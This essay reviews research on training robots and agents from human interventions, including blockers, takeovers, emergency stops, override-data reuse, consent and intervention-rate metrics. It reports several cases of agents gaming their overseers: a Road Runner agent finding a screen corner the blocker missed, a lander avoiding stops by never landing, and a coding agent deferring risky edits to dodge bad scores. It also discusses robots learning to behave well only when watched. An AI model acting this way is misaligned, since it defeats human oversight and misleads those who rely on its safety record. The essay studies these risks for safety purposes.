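Luo and colleagues gave the supervisor in the first row a separate way of rating actions, so it could judge them well even though it walked badly. When the researchers made those ratings less accurate, the trained policies got worse. RLIF therefore needs an operator who intervenes at the right times, even if that operator isn't skilled at the task.

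The method also worked on a real robot arm with a human supervisor. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a 1.5-millimeter tolerance in 20 minutes, including resets and computation, and succeeded in every test. It learned to unfold a cloth with 95 percent success after seven rounds of practice.

### Training a blocker to copy human vetoes

A penalty teaches a robot only after it has tried something bad. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted software agents to learn video games without making a single catastrophic move. A person watched the agent and checked each proposed action. If an action was catastrophic, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A separate neural network, the blocker, then learned to predict these vetoes by minimizing:

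−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the person vetoed the action and 0 if not, and p is the blocker's estimated probability of a veto. The blocker stops an action when p exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold blocks more catastrophic actions but also more harmless ones.

After a human had overseen each game for about 4.5 hours, the blocker took over permanently. It had to prevent catastrophes, defined in Pong as steering the paddle into a forbidden zone near the bottom of the screen and in Space Invaders as shooting one's own barriers. The blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, whereas agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each. The Pong blocker also worked on other agents, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

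Road Runner was harder because the character could die in more varied ways. An agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level. An early blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top edge of the screen to a corner where the blocker failed to detect the danger, and waited for the Coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the training data and retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. Even then, the agent died about once every 10,000 frames, compared with once every 200 without oversight.

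For comparison, other agents received large penalties for catastrophes but had no blocker after the initial human oversight. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because they forgot what they had learned. Once an agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it stopped getting examples of the penalty, and the probability that it would enter the zone sometimes rose again to 0.3.

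The human time needed is roughly:

time per observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × attempted catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds to check each observation, and the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took about 4.4 hours. Once an agent has learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempts one only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would take about 110 days of continuous watching.

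A follow-up study, *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), reduced the data needed by having the agent learn a model of how its environment behaves. The study's blocker was trained on between 500 and 2,000 human-supervised steps, and it caught every bad action in the test set at three of the four training sizes.

The same design could suit a coding agent, with users' refusals of commands serving as the vetoes. But a blocker that imitates people also misses dangers that they miss. One that perfectly imitated Anthropic's testers, for example, would let through 86.4 percent of the planted dangerous commands. Developers would need vetoes from more attentive reviewers, or would have to relabel the commands afterwards.

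### What a stop teaches compared with a takeover

An emergency stop marks the robot's recent behavior as bad but does not show a better alternative. Suppose a warehouse robot can continue, slow down, reverse, or pass on the left or right, and only passing on the left is correct. If staff stop the robot whenever it chooses wrongly, it may need four stops to find the correct action by elimination, and each stop might also be a near miss with a worker. An operator who takes over can demonstrate the correct action immediately.

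| Use of the intervention | After an emergency stop | After a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | No useful action to copy | A series of recovery actions |
| Penalty | The actions that led to the stop count as bad | The same, plus examples of what happens after better actions |
| Blocker | An example of what to veto | The same, plus a possible safe replacement |

Copying human actions can do harm if a program records the stop as one of them. The recorded action is "stand still", and a robot that copies it with a weight of 10 could learn to freeze in aisles.

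A stop also leaves some doubt about which action was wrong. In the invented warehouse record, the robot's controller reacted 1.93 seconds after the worker appeared. At ten decisions a second, the robot had made about 19 decisions by then, and RLIF would penalize the last one. Over many trials, reinforcement learning can apply the penalty to earlier decisions too. With γ at 0.99, a decision 18 steps earlier that made the stop inevitable would still receive about 83 percent of the penalty. But the robot needs varied examples to learn which of those decisions mattered.

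Robots can still learn from stops alone. Luo and colleagues cite a 2020 navigation system by Gregory Kahn and colleagues that learned to predict where a user would halt the robot and to avoid those situations. This suits navigation because a robot can usually take another route. For more delicate tasks, staff could stop the robot immediately and, once the emergency is over, steer it through a similar situation to show it what it should have done.

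### Combining corrections with practice

Since 2024, researchers have increasingly combined corrections with the robot's own trial and error. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues began most tasks with 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practiced, and a person took over when it got stuck or was about to fail. It received a reward when an image classifier detected that the task was complete. The table compares their method, HIL-SERL, with imitation learning on the same amount of human data.

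| Task | Training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Average of all tasks | – | 49.7% | 100% |

The robots were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task instead of 9.6. Copying a human operator would be unlikely to produce that speed. The person intervened often at first and less as the robot improved. Long takeovers that finished the task were unhelpful early in training because they made the robot overestimate its chances of success in the situations that preceded them.

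Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, extended the approach to a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, call the method Recap. It has three steps:

1. The robot attempts a task many times. People label each attempt as a success or failure and take over during some of them.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. An action that improves the prediction enough gets the label "positive", and any other action gets "negative".
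3. The policy trains on all the data with these labels as part of its input. In use, it always receives the label "positive", so it chooses the kind of action that went with progress.

The training maximizes a sum of two terms, where o is what the robot observes, I is the label and α sets the balance between them:

log π(a | o) + α log π(a | I, o)

Amin and colleagues always label human corrections "positive" because they assume that experts always correct well. That would be a poor assumption for a driver who brakes at the last moment, the case RLIF was designed to handle. Amin and colleagues also doubt that corrections alone are enough, because taking over disrupts the task and operators are inconsistent and cannot easily teach details such as speed.

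Training for box assembly in a factory setting took two rounds, each with 600 unassisted attempts and 360 in which an operator could intervene. The test allows ten minutes per box, so the 360 supervised attempts would take up to 60 hours. Boxes completed per hour fell after the first round but doubled by the end of the second. The final policy folded and labeled boxes within the time limit in about 90 percent of attempts. On espresso making and varied laundry, Recap more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations.

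The robot learned box assembly from both corrections and practice, so the results do not show how much the corrections contributed. Practice alone was enough for some easier tasks. Without corrections, the robot became about 50 percent more productive at folding T-shirts and shorts over two rounds. In a separate test, also without corrections, it learned to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up in 97 percent of attempts. Corrections probably matter most when a robot is unlikely to find a solution by itself or when its mistakes are too serious to allow.

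Other teams have since adopted the method or scaled up similar ones. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts Recap to a humanoid that works in shops. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) trained one policy on unassisted runs and human interventions from 16 two-armed robots. The policy averaged a 95 percent success rate on eight tasks, including restocking groceries. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trained with up to 96 robots without adding expert corrections, so large fleets may come to learn more from practice than from human takeovers.

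### What the experiments leave unmeasured

Success rates are a poor measure of rare, severe failures. HIL-SERL assembled a complete shelf in ten out of ten attempts, but a robot that fails a quarter of the time would also succeed in all ten attempts in about one of every 18 such tests. A short test can easily miss a rare fault, as in the staged restart of an AI model. A success rate also counts a box finished too late and a crushed hand as one failure each. Most of Recap's failures at box assembly were harmless because the robot had only run out of time.

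Researchers often use a falling intervention rate as a sign of progress. *ARMADA* (2025) describes a system that detects failures and lets people share control of several robots. Its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. But the rate also falls when people miss more mistakes, as do disengagement counts for self-driving cars. To know whether the robot has improved, researchers would have to count the missed mistakes too.

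Few people have taken part in these experiments. Liu and colleagues used one operator per task, and in the study by Saunders and colleagues, two of the researchers supervised the games. *Q-OIL* (2026), which compares a new method with HG-DAgger, Sirius and RLIF, used four participants in simulation and one on the real robot. Someone more cautious, or slower to react, would produce different training data.

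It is also unclear how safely these robots behave without supervision. In Liu and colleagues' study, the human and robot together completed every task, but the human was there to prevent failures. Many studies test the final policy without assistance, including *ReF-HIL* (2026), which trained a robot arm on five tasks with human corrections. These tests measure whether the robot can finish a familiar task alone, but they don't show what it does when a child walks into the room or a part breaks in a way that no operator has corrected.

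Saunders and colleagues measured what their agent would have done without its blocker. After mastering Pong, it still attempted a forbidden move about once in 80 games. Developers of physical robots could run a similar test by removing the robot's supervisor but keeping its independent protective stops active. They could then stage the kinds of problems that supervisors used to catch and count how often those stops were triggered.

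## Whether override data should be reused for training

A company that keeps records of human interventions for safety already has much of what it would need to retrain its machines. In experiments, robot arms and cars have learned from such records. These results do not settle whether retraining makes a supervised machine safer, or whether the people who intervened should have a say in it.

### The case for reuse

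Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *LaND*, gave an early and clear version of the case. Their small wheeled robot drove along sidewalks while a person followed with a remote control. The person switched off the robot's autonomy if it hit something or strayed into a street or driveway. Developers usually study such disengagements to find bugs, but Kahn and colleagues argued that they are also a "direct learning signal". The general argument for reuse has three premises:

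1. Interventions mark the places where the system fails.
2. Such cases are rare in other data.
3. The person's response is better than what the machine was doing.

Interventions mostly marked failures on the sidewalk, where the person had only three reasons to intervene. Ordinary drivers have many more. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers whose cars could steer and control their own speed. After they removed unclear cases and those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, 6,206 takeovers (38 percent) remained. If a program had counted every takeover as a failure, most of its training examples would have been routine maneuvers or unclear cases.

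Test drivers also take over for routine reasons, which is partly why California dropped its disengagement reports. Commenters had asked for that change, according to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. A company that supported it would be inconsistent if it labeled every disengagement as a failure in its training data.

Even when a robot has clearly failed, people disagree about when to step in. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two operators watch 100 videos of failed robot tasks five times each and mark when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13 percent differed by more than 3.3 seconds, so a penalty on the last action before an intervention could easily fall on a harmless one. Stricter instructions may not solve this. *Real-world Reinforcement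 Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) sets out a procedure for when to intervene but calls it impractical for operators to follow strictly.

Hazards that nobody notices are a more serious problem, because they produce no override. *MILE* (2025) describes a method that also learns from when the supervisor does nothing, on the theory that her inaction is informative. This is sensible if she watches closely, but if she catches only half of the hazards, the system's behavior during the other half enters the training data as if she approved of it.

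The premise that these cases are rare in other data is the best supported, since people who demonstrate a task seldom get into trouble. But rarity also limits what a program can learn. The sidewalk robot had 1,926 disengagements in 17.4 kilometers, or one every nine meters. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 47,000 kilometers per disengagement for self-driving cars in the United States. At that rate, a given failure may appear only once, hidden among false alarms. Operators who intervene often also supply more of the data than those who seldom do, whether or not their judgment is better. Override data also doesn't help with hazards that every operator missed.

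Human corrections are often better than the robot's own actions, but not reliably. In a pilot study for *Q-OIL*, eight people supervised simulated robot arms, and the researchers used a well-trained reference policy to estimate the value of each action. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections. In 30.1 percent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from completing its task. These estimates measure progress, not safety, so moving the arm away from a person's hand would count as a loss. Still, they suggest that a program should not copy every correction as if an expert had made it, especially after a false alarm, when the robot may have been doing fine.

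Drivers often take over from the automation late. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 percent of them, the time to collision (how long until impact at the current speeds) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Brakes take time to work, so this doesn't mean that the drivers made things worse. But their response only shows how to recover from a dangerous situation, and leaves out the earlier driving that would have avoided it.

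Developers don't need the third premise if they penalize whatever the robot did just before an intervention, as Luo and colleagues did, instead of training it to copy the person. Reuse then depends even more on interventions marking real failures.

### What else the machine may learn

A learning system may learn to rely on anything that predicts an intervention, whether or not it has to do with the danger. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) gives the example of a car that learns to brake by watching a human driver. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the car learns to brake when the light is on. As *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) explains, the hazard on the road causes both the braking and the light, but the learner may rely on the light instead.

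Override data can contain misleading cues about the supervisor, such as whether one is watching. Suppose a warehouse robot makes the same risky turn 100 times in an aisle where someone is watching and 100 times in an aisle where nobody is. The supervisor stops it 80 times in the watched aisle and never in the other. If training treats each stop as a penalty, the robot might learn to turn carefully only in the watched aisle.

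When training penalizes overrides, a robot may also learn to avoid the supervisor more easily than the hazard. Recognizing a dangerous turn can require many varied examples, while a single simple cue may show where people tend to intervene. Training reinforces whatever reduces the penalties, so the robot could learn to avoid supervision without aiming to deceive anyone.

There is strong evidence that a system can avoid penalties without doing its job. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lunar lander with emergency stops that triggered when it descended too fast near the ground. A lander trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. Kahn and colleagues' assumption that a robot that avoids disengagements will also perform its task did not hold here. The lander learned to land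 when training also kept it close to an earlier policy that contained some knowledge of the task.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains its commercial coding agent on users' reactions, as often as every five hours. In a comparison test, the share of the agent's edits that users kept rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. But the agent twice learned to avoid bad scores without getting better at the work. In one case it put off risky edits, which the developers discovered through monitoring. They corrected the scoring both times. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, which is probably true of failures that users can see.

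The worry that a robot would learn when human supervisors are watching is plausible, but there is much less evidence for it. The lander's supervisor was a program, and Cursor's agent exploited the scoring rules, not the absence of a person. These studies don't show how often robots learn this or how much data it takes.

### When fewer interventions mean more danger

Kahn and colleagues describe a general consensus that better systems have fewer disengagements, but a drop in disengagements can't prove improvement by itself. For example, it would not be enough to show that a warehouse's robots had improved if the warehouse retrained them on override data and compared 1,000 hours of operation before and after.

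| Per 1,000 hours | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 12.5 | 8 | −36% |
| Share that supervisors catch | 80% | 50% | −30 points |
| Interventions | 10 | 4 | −60% |
| Missed hazards | 2.5 | 4 | +60% |

The last two rows follow from the first two:

interventions = hazards × share caught

missed hazards = hazards × (1 − share caught)

The robots have improved, but the people around them face more hazards that nobody stops. A manager who sees only the interventions would conclude that safety has improved by 60 percent. To keep the number of missed hazards from rising, supervisors would have to catch at least 69 percent of the hazards that remain.

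The share of hazards that supervisors catch can fall because they watch less closely when the robots rarely fail. It can also fall while they stay just as alert, because retraining mainly removes the hazards that people notice. If retraining had removed six of the ten noticed hazards and changed nothing else, four noticed and 2.5 unnoticed ones would remain, and supervisors would catch 62 percent. The other 1.5 missed hazards in the example must come from inattention or from new robot behavior that people don't recognize as dangerous.

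The warehouse can estimate the share of hazards that staff catch by staging a known number of them. If staff catch 50 out of 100, the true share is probably between 40 and 60 percent. At that share, four interventions per 1,000 hours would mean between 2.7 and 6 missed hazards over the same period. Even the lower figure is slightly worse than the 2.5 missed before retraining.

### Purpose, consent and changed behavior

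A worker stops a robot to protect someone. If her employer then uses the record of that stop to train a commercial product, data collected for safety serves a purpose she may never have agreed to. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids organizations from using personal data for purposes incompatible with the one they collected it for. Using the record to fix the fault that made her press the button is much closer to that original purpose than using it to build a better robot to sell to other warehouses.

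Asking an operator for consent to reuse her override data helps only if she can refuse, which is hard when the request comes from her manager. She may also be training her replacement, since each good correction brings the robot closer to working without her. An agreement with a union or works council could give staff more influence than individual consent forms, for example over which records the company may use and what happens to their jobs.

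Withdrawing consent is difficult once training has begun. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated robots that three scripted users corrected in turn, then tried to remove one user's influence. They compared the results with a rerun of the whole simulation without that user. When users had taken full control of the robot, repeating the remaining training sessions in their original order matched the rerun as closely as random variation in training allowed. Deleting the user's data and retraining on the rest in one pass did not, because it lost the order of the sessions.

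When users had only nudged the robot, none of the methods Pathak and Krishna tested succeeded in removing a departed user's influence. Each recorded nudge contained part of the robot's own action, which that user had helped to shape. A company that promises a right to withdraw therefore has to prepare before training by keeping an ordered log of corrections and saved copies of the policy. The log must also link each correction to a person, at least by a code, which makes anonymity harder to protect.

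Operators may also use a stop differently if they know that it will help train the robot. They might stop a robot just to correct its future behavior, or hesitate to stop it for fear of making it too cautious. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found a change of this kind in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, which studied a bargaining game over small sums of money. People who believed that they were training an AI were more likely to insist on a fair share, even when this cost them money. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants each, and the change persisted after the researchers told people that their choices no longer trained the AI.

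An emergency leaves less time for such thoughts. But in a follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) concluded that people training an AI relied more on intuition than calculation, so time pressure may not remove the effect. The game cannot show whether operators would press a stop button earlier or later.

### The cost of refusing

People also die when companies refuse to learn from known failures. Suppose retraining cuts hazards from 12.5 to 8 per 1,000 hours and supervisors still catch 80 percent of them. Missed hazards then fall from 2.5 to 1.6 per 1,000 hours. In a fleet that runs 10 million hours a year, supervisors would miss 9,000 fewer hazards. If one in 1,000 of those would have killed someone, retraining would save nine lives a year. A worker's objection to training on her button press seems fairly weak compared with that benefit, provided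 that the company protects her identity and does not use the record against her.

This reply supports learning from failures in some form, but not necessarily training on raw override data. After the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers changed the rule that held back braking, and they did not need to retrain anything on drivers' takeovers. The reply is strongest when the fault lies inside a learned policy, where engineers cannot find a rule to edit.

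### Four ways to separate the data

| Option | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No reuse | The original purpose of the record | A way to correct faults that engineers cannot fix by hand |
| Reuse for testing only | An independent check on new versions | Direct learning from people's corrections |
| Reuse of takeovers but not emergency stops | People's freedom to press the button without changing the product | Lessons from many of the most serious hazards |
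| Reuse after review | Much of the training value, with fewer false labels | Time, money and the cases held back for testing |

Under a **no-reuse** policy, override records are not used for training, but investigators can still read them after an incident. This is the easiest policy to explain to staff and to check.

**Testing only** means that engineers rebuild each failure in a simulator and require every new version to handle it. The company can also use the records to train people. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans, 2025) studied 183 interventions by safety drivers sitting in cars that 25 trainees were driving remotely. The trainees needed significantly fewer interventions after their first 400 kilometers, and Hans identified four common situations that their training could target. For machines, the main weakness is that the tests become less reliable with reuse. If developers build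 fifty versions and release whichever passes the most tests, the override data has shaped the product even though no version was trained on it, so they need a supply of new cases.

Excluding emergency stops from the training data does little harm to an imitation learner, because a stop contains no useful action to copy. But if the company drops the whole trip, such as one where the robot skidded in the rain, the remaining data makes the robot look safer than it is. Engineers would then have to recreate the missing situations in a simulator. If only takeovers are used for training, operators could also choose between a stop and a takeover according to what they want the robot to learn.

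**Review** is meant to remove false alarms before the data is used for training. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), another study of remote driving, kept only the interventions in which the safety driver was right to take control and the remote driver was at fault. Zhou and colleagues automated the review for robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou. Their program checks whether nearby road users behaved in a way that the car had rarely encountered. If so, it generates variations of the scene for training, which helped the car handle the original case and similar ones. If not, it discards the takeover as casual. That rule would also discard a real failure in a familiar situation, so a person should check a sample of the rejected cases.

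Reviewers would also remove cues about the supervisor, such as the state of the radio handset, but they cannot remove them all. A colleague standing in the aisle may be the supervisor, but the robot must also avoid hitting her, so hiding her from the training images would be dangerous. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for hiding misleading cues that, under certain assumptions, never hides anything that actually influences the expert. The paper demonstrates the method on two control tasks that are much simpler than operating in a busy warehouse.

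Holding back some cases for testing shrinks the training set further. If 38 percent of 1,000 takeovers remain after review, as in Wang and Zhou's data, and the company holds back a fifth of those, it has 304 cases for training and 76 for testing. With 76 cases, it can measure a pass rate of 90 percent to within about seven percentage points.

For now, a reasonable default is to train on reviewed takeovers where failures, such as a badly stacked pallet, do little harm, and to use data from emergency stops only for testing, so that the stop button has, as far as possible, no purpose except stopping the machine.

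An experiment could decide between the options if it counted missed hazards as well as interventions. A company would start from one policy, develop it separately under each option, and randomly assign the versions to its warehouses. Reviewers who did not know which version they were watching would search the recordings for hazards that supervisors had missed. The experiment would need about 40,000 robot-hours per option to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 2.5 to 1.6 missed hazards per 1,000 hours. A hundred robots per option, working sixteen hours a day, would reach that in 25 days. The company should also repeat the training several times, because training results vary.

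Two smaller tests would address the remaining objections. Engineers would stage the same hazards with and without a supervisor present, in a closed hall with dummies instead of workers. If a retrained robot behaved worse when nobody was watching, the company should go back to using override data only for testing. The company would also truthfully tell a randomly chosen half of its operators that their stops will train the robots, and promise the other half that theirs will not. If the first group pressed the button later than the second in staged emergencies, the company should exclude emergency stops from training. If neither problem appeared and reviewed reuse led to the fewest missed hazards, the safety case for it would be strong. If reviewed reuse did no better than using the data only for testing, the company would have little reason to ask its workers for permission to train on it.
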